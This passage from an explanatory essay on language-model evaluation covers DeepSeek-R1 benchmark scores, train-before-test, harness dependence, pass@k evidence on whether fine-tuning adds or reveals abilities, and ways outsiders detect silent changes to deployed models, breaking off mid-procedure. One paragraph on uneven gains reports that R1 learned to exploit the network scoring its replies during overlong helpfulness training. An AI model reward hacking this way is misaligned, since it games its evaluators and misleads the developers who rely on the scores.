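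*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, compares the models on 20 benchmarks. These are the percentage scores on 13 of them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese competition maths | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | Maths of mixed difficulty | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
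| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| FRAMES | Questions on long documents | 73.3 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in Chinese | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
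| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Quality of open-ended replies | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored 45 points above V3 on CNMO and 45 points below it on AlpacaEval. Their averages over these 13 benchmarks are within a point of each other, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the models were equally capable.

R1 beat V3 on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, by margins from less than 1 point on a reading test to 41 points on AIME. It scored 2.8 points lower on IF-Eval and 4.3 points lower on C-SimpleQA.

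The large differences are far too big to be chance, but some of the small ones could be. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and although DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each, a different set of 30 could easily have moved the scores by several points. The 2-point difference between R1-Zero and R1 on AIME therefore doesn't show which is better at competition maths.

R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of its training. From the same pretrained weights, DeepSeek's chat training produced a model that scored 39%, and its reasoning training produced one that scored nearly 80%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7% without changing the weights. Whether the training gave the model new abilities or drew out ones it already had is a separate dispute.

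### Why the gains are uneven

The pattern mostly follows what DeepSeek rewarded. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in maths, programming and logic, and the model improved at all three. It did not reward the model for following a request to use a certain number of paragraphs, and R1-Zero did badly on IF-Eval. R1's scores at each stage of training follow the same pattern. The last stage added rewards for replies people would prefer, and AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 while AIME rose by less than 2 points.

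R1 also improved less at software repair than at short programming problems, gaining 7 points over V3 on SWE-bench Verified and 30 on LiveCodeBench. Checking a repair means running a whole project's tests, which takes longer than checking the answer to a short problem. DeepSeek says this made reinforcement learning on software engineering too slow to do on a large scale.

Rewarding a model for one thing can also make it worse at another. When DeepSeek trained for too long on the reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The model had learned to exploit the network that scored its replies, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In a separate test on a smaller model, a reward for sticking to one language made the reasoning easier to read but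 slightly lowered a coding score.

Longer reasoning helps some tasks much more than others. R1-Zero's replies grew steadily during training, and words that suggest checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. On maths problems graded by difficulty, its score rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level, while on the three easiest levels it soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. More thinking lets a model catch an error in a long calculation, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned, which is probably why the SimpleQA score rose by only about 5 points. The MMLU score hardly changed either, though V3 was already close to 90% and had less room to improve.

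R1-Zero beat V3 by 14 points on LiveCodeBench but lost to it by 37 on Aider-Polyglot, although both involve writing code. The answer format probably explains the difference. In DeepSeek's Aider tests, the model had to write its changes as edits in a set format. R1-Zero's training did little to teach such formats, so many of its failures may be correct ideas in an unusable form, as with the patches that GLM 5.1 wrote through the minimal OpenClaw adapter. DeepSeek doesn't break down the failures, so this explanation is a guess. R1, which also trained on code-engineering data, scored 53.3 on Aider-Polyglot.

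Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, because it changes weights that the old skills depended on. Researchers call this forgetting. Some of DeepSeek's results could be mistaken for it. After its first stage of training, R1 scored 59.0 on AIME, 19 points below R1-Zero. But DeepSeek had trained this early version of R1 from the pretrained model, not from R1-Zero, so it had no R1-Zero skills to lose. R1's lower scores than V3 on IF-Eval and C-SimpleQA don't show forgetting either, because R1 and V3 were fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model.

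A better candidate for forgetting is the last stage of R1's own training, during which its C-SimpleQA score fell from 66.9 to 63.7. But that stage also rewarded safe replies, so R1 may instead have started to decline some questions it could still answer. Counting the refusals would help to tell these explanations apart. DeepSeek did take a common precaution against forgetting by mixing other material into R1's training, including some of the general examples it had used for V3.

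### Giving every model the same preparation

DeepSeek trained and tested R1 on competition maths, but tried to keep the test questions out of the training data. Its maths problems for post-training came only from competitions held before 2023, and it deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or solution. This filter removed about six million texts from the maths pretraining data alone, though DeepSeek admits that it can't catch paraphrased questions.

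Such filters guard against memorised answers but not against extra training on the same kind of problem, and R1 had far more of that training than V3. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer who wants a model to be good at maths ought to train it on maths, so this isn't cheating. But developers do it to different degrees, and a benchmark score doesn't show how much.

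Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice examples before testing it. They tried this on base models from before and after November 2023, using MMLU and a set of school maths problems. For a given amount of pretraining compute, the newer models had scored clearly higher on both, but this advantage largely disappeared after the fine-tuning. It apparently came from training on more material resembling the tests, not from learning more per unit of compute.

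In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Benchmarks often rank the same two models differently, even when they are supposed to test similar skills. After the shared training, the rankings agreed much more, which suggests that unequal preparation had caused a good part of the disagreement.

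Suppose model A scores 70% on a test of tax questions and model B scores 55%. A tester fine-tunes both on the same 2,000 solved questions, and A then scores 74% and B 73%. The original 15-point gap matters to anyone who uses the models without further training, but almost all of it came from a difference in preparation. A company that plans to train a model on its own tax questions should choose between them on price. If B had reached only 60% after fine-tuning, the company would have reason to think A's advantage was more lasting.

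The method compares latent capability, with the practice set as the stated amount of further training. It is better suited to comparing pretrained models than to comparing two models built on the same one. V3 and R1 differ only in their post-training, so enough training on the same data would make them alike and erase the difference the tester wanted to measure. A small amount would be more informative. If V3 caught up with R1 on AIME after training on a few hundred solved problems, the gain from R1's extra training would be easy to reproduce.

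The content of the practice set also matters. R1 gets many of its answers through long reasoning. If the practice set contained only questions and short answers, it might teach R1 to skip that reasoning, which could lower its score. The same training, like the same harness, may suit some models better than others.

PostTrainBench uses the opposite design, keeping the pretrained models fixed to compare ways of training them. According to Epoch AI, an AI agent receives small base models and a fixed compute budget, then chooses its own data and training method. The final score averages results across four base models and seven benchmarks. Because every agent starts from the same weights, a higher score must come from better post-training, though the agent's harness may have contributed to that.

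### Moving a fine-tuned model to another harness

Training on records of an agent at work can also make a model depend on the harness the agent used, because the model learns that harness's tool names, edit format and way of signalling that a task is finished along with the skill itself. This would explain the losses of up to 29 points that Thangarajah and colleagues found when they moved fine-tuned models to a new harness. The largest loss exceeds what GPT-4 gained from all of OpenAI's post-training in METR's test. Base models' scores varied less between harnesses, but a model that solves few tasks in any harness has fewer points to lose.

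The 29-point loss is a worst case. DeepSWE-preview scored only 3 points lower outside the harness it was trained in. The loss presumably depends on how much the two harnesses differ and how varied the training was.

Even a plain prompt can favour one version of a model over another. METR had to put a demonstration in the prompt before GPT-4's pretrained version would act as an agent at all. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's scores, so DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem directly. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. If a tester ran a pretrained model and a reasoning model trained from it in the same harness, with the same prompt full of examples, the reasoning model would be at a disadvantage. Without the examples, the pretrained model might fail to do the task in any recognisable form.

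For this reason, a tester who wants to know what fine-tuning achieved should run the old and new weights in at least two harnesses, including one not used in training. Suppose the old weights solve 20% of tasks in the training harness and 18% in the unfamiliar one, and the new weights solve 50% and 25%. Customers would then see a gain of 30 points if they use the training harness, but only 7 if they use the other. Some of the 23-point difference may be easy to recover, for instance by renaming the unfamiliar harness's tools to match the ones the model learned. Trying this would show how much of the difference came from the tool names.

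## Does fine-tuning add abilities or reveal them?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Before this training, the model may have always solved about 5 of the 30 problems and never solved the others, in which case the training added new abilities. Or it may have solved every problem about once in six attempts, in which case the training only made an existing ability reliable. Average accuracy would be about the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires results from repeated attempts at each problem.

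### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. A tester could measure pass@k by drawing exactly k answers to each problem, but the result would be noisy. It's better to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 67% in this example and is too low on average.

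Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After fine-tuning, the model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60% |

The curves cross between eight and nine attempts. The tuned model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can generate 50 answers and tell which of them is right. After fine-tuning, the model solved six of the problems reliably but could no longer solve the other four.

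### The case that training mostly reveals

Real models show the same crossing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers a program could check. The tasks were maths, programming and problems that include pictures. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its tuned version at 128 attempts.

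The effect grew as training went on. These are the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition maths problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and barely lowered the pass rate at 256 attempts (pass@256). The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

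The tuned models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the tuned model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those. The base model assigned high probability to the tuned model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

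A common training algorithm called GRPO may explain the result. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are zero too and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is only an 8% chance that any of them succeed. Training on easier problems also makes whatever works on them more likely and everything else less likely,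 including rare approaches that a harder problem might need.

Fine-tuning requires only a small change to the model, which also suggests that much of the ability was already there. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes training a reasoning model through an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The adapter had about 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning and recovered 73 to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. But 0.03% of a 32-billion-parameter model would still be almost 10 million parameters, enough to store a good deal of new information.

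Nathan Lambert of Interconnects makes a similar argument based on the amount of data used. Developers once fine-tuned models on millions of worked maths solutions, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now improves models much more. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps the same chassis and engine but makes the car much faster by working on everything else. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, because the pretraining data may have contained it.

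### Does longer training help?

The run in the table above lasted 450 steps and used only maths problems. A team at NVIDIA suspected that such runs were too short and too narrow for a model to discover anything, and developed ProRL, a method that trains for longer. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for around 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

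During a long training run, a model tends to settle on a few approaches and stop trying others. To delay this, NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature and penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. It periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version so that the penalty wouldn't keep the model close to its starting point throughout training. Pass@1 rose by 15 points in maths, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles.

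Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then retested two ProRL models with very large numbers of attempts, from 1,024 to 16,384 per question. (Four of them had also worked on ProRL.) They sorted the questions by which model solved them at least once. For the later ProRL model, the results were:

| | Starting model solves | Starting model fails |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL model solves | 2,388 | 48 |
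| ProRL model fails | 175 | 793 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. Some of both changes are due to luck, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in any given test. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a graph, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored only 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, the earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts, as we would expect if training had added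 a new ability. So longer training seems to have expanded the range of problems the model can solve on a few tasks while narrowing it overall.

All the other models that Wu and colleagues tested also lost more questions than they gained, although the differences were often small. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 and lost 23, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

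Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this loss. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and the same set of maths problems. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). Reinforcement learning reduced the number of solvable problems on four of six benchmarks, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it on none. Yue and colleagues found something similar with distillation, in which a small model learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The small model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's. A stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the smaller one would never have tried.

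### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high score at large k may therefore be weak evidence that the base model can do the maths.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains much of the crossing. They count an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and the reasoning is correct and complete. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version tuned by reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model mark each one several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught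 up as usual. When the reasoning also had to be right, the tuned model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model couldn't have seen those problems in training.

The effect didn't appear on every test set. On two easier maths sets, the base model soon found correct solutions. On Minerva, which has many physics questions, the tuned model showed no improvement. The marking is also open to question, because the 8-billion-parameter model that did it makes mistakes, and a rule that counts incomplete reasoning as wrong will penalise a base model for skipping steps it could have written out.

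Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. For the hardest school maths questions that the base model could solve, they found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 out of 25. For the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the figure was 5 out of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate what base models can do on hard maths problems with short answers, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

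The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues explain why rewarding only the final answer should improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it earns a positive advantage on average, and training makes it more common. This argument applies only when the group of attempts contains both successes and failures. It explains how a model gets better at reasoning it can sometimes do already, but not what happens on problems where the model always fails.

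### Agents and outside help

Most of these experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent also gets information from its surroundings, which might let it learn things it couldn't have produced alone. *KARL* (2026) reports the best-known result of this kind. The software company Databricks used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. One version, KARL-TREC, learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts.

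Databricks measured the best score among k attempts rather than pass@k, because a report can be partly right. After three rounds of training, one attempt by KARL-TREC scored about as well as the original model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the original's best of sixteen. Training raised the score at every number of attempts tested, and Databricks concluded that it had done more than sharpen existing behaviour.

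However, the test stopped at 16 attempts, and the maths curves often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts. In the invented example above, the tuned model's two attempts (59%) also beat the base model's eight (57%), yet the base model was ahead from the ninth attempt on. KARL-TREC's lead is larger and is good evidence of extended reach for anyone who makes up to 16 attempts, but it doesn't show what the base model would do with 500.

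Databricks also looked at questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. A second version, trained to identify people and things from scattered clues, solved 37% of these at least once, although Databricks had left them out of its training. Some of these successes would have happened without the training. A model with a 3% chance of solving a question has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 39% chance of at least one success in the next 16 attempts. Giving the original model another 16 attempts would show how many of the questions it had failed only through bad luck. Luck can't explain the rise in the average score from 45% to 60%, though.

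Part of that rise came from better compaction of the search history. Databricks tested this separately by having the trained model write the summaries while the original model did all the searching, and the score rose from 44% to 54%. The original model could already write summaries, but training taught it what to keep.

A teacher's solutions can also supply what a model's own attempts lack. Cai and colleagues first had a model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the ones it could barely solve and the ones just out of its reach. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems of each kind, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the version with a teacher raised it by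 9.8. Two of the three tests were AIME sets, where guessing inflates scores at 256 attempts, but it should inflate them for all the models. If the gain holds up, a few dozen worked solutions were enough for reinforcement learning to start working on problems that had given it no signal.

### Reweighting or extending what a model can reach

A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking, no training can make a previously impossible output possible. Li and Liu propose a more practical test in their May 2026 position paper, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as what it can produce with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviour within that range more likely, while creation extends the range.

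Their mathematics shows how much reweighting can achieve alone. If training maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1. Each correct answer then gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, over each wrong one. A model that was right once in 10,000 attempts would become right 69% of the time. A model that was right once in a billion attempts would reach only 0.002%. A huge jump in a benchmark score can therefore be pure elicitation, and the same training on a slightly harder problem may seem to do nothing.

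Li and Liu sort behaviour into four kinds: what a model does routinely, what it does rarely, what it could reach only through a series of unlikely steps, and what is out of reach altogether. Post-training can change how often the first two occur. Reaching the third requires changing how the model arrives at its answers, for example with a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. KARL's searches through documents might qualify. Li and Liu also point out that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, while reinforcement learning close to the original model may only elicit one, so the name of the method doesn't determine whether training has added an ability or revealed it.

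The proposal helps state the question but gives no way to answer it. Li and Liu tested no models, and they say there is no single way to measure accessible support. The formula also describes an ideal result of training with a penalty. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty in their main experiments and the range of solvable problems still shrank, so something else must have kept those models close to what they could already do.

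### How much the training data had to supply

As Harding and Sharadin suggested, a model that learns a skill very cheaply probably had it already. Otherwise, the training examples have to supply the missing knowledge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this idea into a quantity that a developer can calculate from training logs. For n training examples,

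excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the answer to example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A loss measured in bits is the length of the message needed to convey the right answer to the model, given its predictions. The sum is the number of bits needed to convey all the answers to a model that learns as it goes, and the second term is the number needed to convey the same number of answers to the finished model. The difference is the information the model took from the data and can use on new examples.

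Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer, and training on 1,000 examples brings both down to 0.2 bits. The first model reaches 0.2 after ten examples, so it absorbed 10 × (2 − 0.2) = 18 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so it absorbed 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits. Comparing accuracy before and after training would not distinguish the two models. But the first needed just enough information to recognise the task, which suggests it could already do it, while the second had to learn most of it from the examples.

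A developer can also track how the measure changes as the training set grows. The information absorbed per example should fall steadily if training elicits an existing ability, because later examples have little to add. It may rise at first if training teaches a new ability, because a model sometimes has to learn several pieces before any of them helps. If the answers are shuffled at random, the total should be about zero, which checks that the measure isn't just recording training effort.

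The paper works through simplified mathematical cases and previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In those experiments, teaching a model multiplication first made a later task look like elicitation and cut the information that task needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

The measure covers only supervised fine-tuning, which is its main limitation for the dispute over reasoning models. Reinforcement learning gives the model no answers to encode, so it would need a different calculation. The result also depends on the learning rate and the rest of the training method, so two developers could get different figures for the same model and data. A model that only has to learn an answer format will absorb information quickly at the start, which can hide slower growth in ability, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring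 only the words that carry the answer.

### Component skills and full solutions

A model may have every skill that a problem requires and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measures full solutions and individual steps separately. Full-solution support is how often a model produces a complete correct solution within a given number of attempts. Component coverage is how well it performs each step when told which step to do.

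Qu built a task in which both were easy to control. One operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other, G, adds 3 to the first digit (dropping any tens). F turns 52817 into 28175, and G then turns that into 58175. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including at least one of each. Qu gave three small models different lessons, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. This table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after the reinforcement learning:

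| Earlier lessons | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

In the third row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly separately but never solved a combined problem, and reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models. After 100 combined examples they solved a few problems, and the same reinforcement learning then worked. In the fourth row, pass@64 rose as well as pass@1, so training let these models solve problems they previously could not solve in 64 attempts. In the last row, Qwen3-1.7B could already solve most problems in 64 attempts, and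 training mainly made it more reliable, raising its pass@1 from 75% to 99%.

According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning built on those rare successes. The 150 test problems were too few to reveal them, so Gemma seemed to break the rule when its score rose from 0% to 50% after it learned F and G separately.

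The component tests worked less well. The models in the second row had learned F alone and met G only inside combined problems. They could use G in a full solution but almost always failed when asked to do G alone, so a tester who relied on the component test would have concluded that they lacked the skill. Qu acknowledges that the component scores haven't yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support doesn't. Component testing is harder on real problems, because there are many ways to divide a proof or a program into steps. The models were tiny and the task artificial, so the experiment shows how the three outcomes can arise, but not which of them is common in practice.

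### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that fine-tuning revealed an ability is that the original model, given a suitable prompt, can already do the same tasks through sound reasoning within a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, so those models may have been capable of more. The evidence is stronger if a few examples produce most of the gain, or if the tuned model's lead shrinks steadily as the number of attempts grows.

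To show that fine-tuning added an ability, a developer should find new problems that the tuned model solves and the original doesn't, with enough attempts to make luck unlikely. The tuned model's lead should last as attempts increase, and the original should still fail with better prompts. Evidence that the training set had to supply a lot of information would support the same conclusion. A higher score on a single attempt could mean that fine-tuning either added an ability or revealed one. The same is true of a gap like the one between GPT-4o and o3 on the capability index, because outsiders can't sample the pretrained network behind them thousands of times. The experiments here used open models, most of them small, and much less reinforcement learning than leading developers can afford.

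The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on short maths and programming problems reveals abilities the model already had. Fine-tuning seems to add abilities when a stronger model supplies solutions, and perhaps when an agent learns from its surroundings.

No number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so even 1,024 failures are consistent with a rate of almost 0.3%. Reinforcement learning with enough attempts might find successes that rare and make them more frequent, as it did with Gemma.

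Whether fine-tuning adds an ability or reveals one depends on how many attempts the model gets. On the graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL added 84 points with one attempt and none with 2,048. Which result matters depends on how much time and money each attempt takes and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 100 times and keep a version that passes, so an ability that appears once in 50 attempts is already useful. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug will read one answer and has no way to check it. For the patient, a model that is right once in 50 attempts doesn't have the ability, and fine-tuning that makes it right every time has added it.

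## How can outsiders tell that a deployed model has changed?

Researchers who compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions know which weights they are running, but customers of a commercial service usually know only its name. The company can change almost any layer behind that name. It can fine-tune the model, lower the default reasoning effort or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). It can store the weights less precisely (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes worse. It can also send some requests to different hardware or to a different model, and any of these layers can break.

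*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. That assurance covers only the weights, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can change while the weights stay the same.

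### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. They compared the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had released in March and June, and asked each one whether 500 numbers were prime. These were the shares of correct answers:

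| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |

The prompt asked the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 skipped the steps and usually just wrote "No". This cut GPT-4's average reply from 821 characters to about 4.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in an earlier test of whether the models could identify primes were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". The March version of GPT-4 wrote long replies that contained little actual checking. In one, it listed the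 possible factors correctly, then said that none of them divided the number, although it hadn't tried any.

A balanced test set, half primes and half composites, would have exposed this. Let h be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and f the share of composites that it calls prime. Then

accuracy on primes alone = h

accuracy on a balanced set = (h + 1 − f) / 2

A model that ignores the number has h equal to f, so it scores 50% on the balanced set whatever its favourite answer is. On primes alone, it can score anything from 0 to 100%. Here is an invented example of a model that does have some ability:

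| | Primes judged correctly | Composites judged correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| After a change of habit | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| After a loss of ability | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A test on primes alone shows the same 30-point fall in accuracy for both updates. A balanced set of primes and composites shows that the first update mainly made the model less likely to answer "prime" whatever the number, while the second reduced its accuracy to chance.

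Balanced accuracy can still miss an ability if the model gives almost the same answer every time. A model that answers "composite" for nearly every number will score close to 50%, even if it assigns "prime" a higher probability for primes than for composites. To find out whether the ability remains, the tester would have to try other prompts or, if the service reports probabilities, check whether they differ between primes and composites.

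Chen and colleagues' other alarming result had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that an online judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the judge reject it. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct. On visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by 2 points, and the two versions gave identical answers to about 90% of the puzzles.

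Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that its capability had declined. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. Such a change can still break a developer's software overnight if the software expects bare code. Their reply also doesn't show that GPT-4 lost no capability, because if a model was guessing in both months compared, its answers are little evidence of its ability either way.

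### Running the same tests every day

Chen and colleagues studied two versions that OpenAI had labelled, but outsiders often lack such labels. To catch an unannounced change, someone has to keep testing the service. Marginlab's public tracker does this for Claude Code. It runs 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day and combines the results by week and month, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. With 50 tasks, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 points to count as significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks and to 2.3 with four weeks' 1,400.

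Daily testing is good at catching a collapse in performance but slow to catch a small decline. It also costs money. Chauvin and colleagues describe an earlier project, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing the outputs themselves

A pass rate reduces each reply to right or wrong and discards everything else in the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies directly. Their test asks whether two services produce the same distribution of outputs, meaning the same replies with the same probabilities. The second "service" can be the published weights running on the tester's own computer, or the same service at an earlier date. The procedure is:

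1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from both services, with the same sampling settings.
2. For two replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they contain the same token. Average this count over pairs from the first service (W₁), pairs from the second (W₂), and pairs with one reply from each (B).
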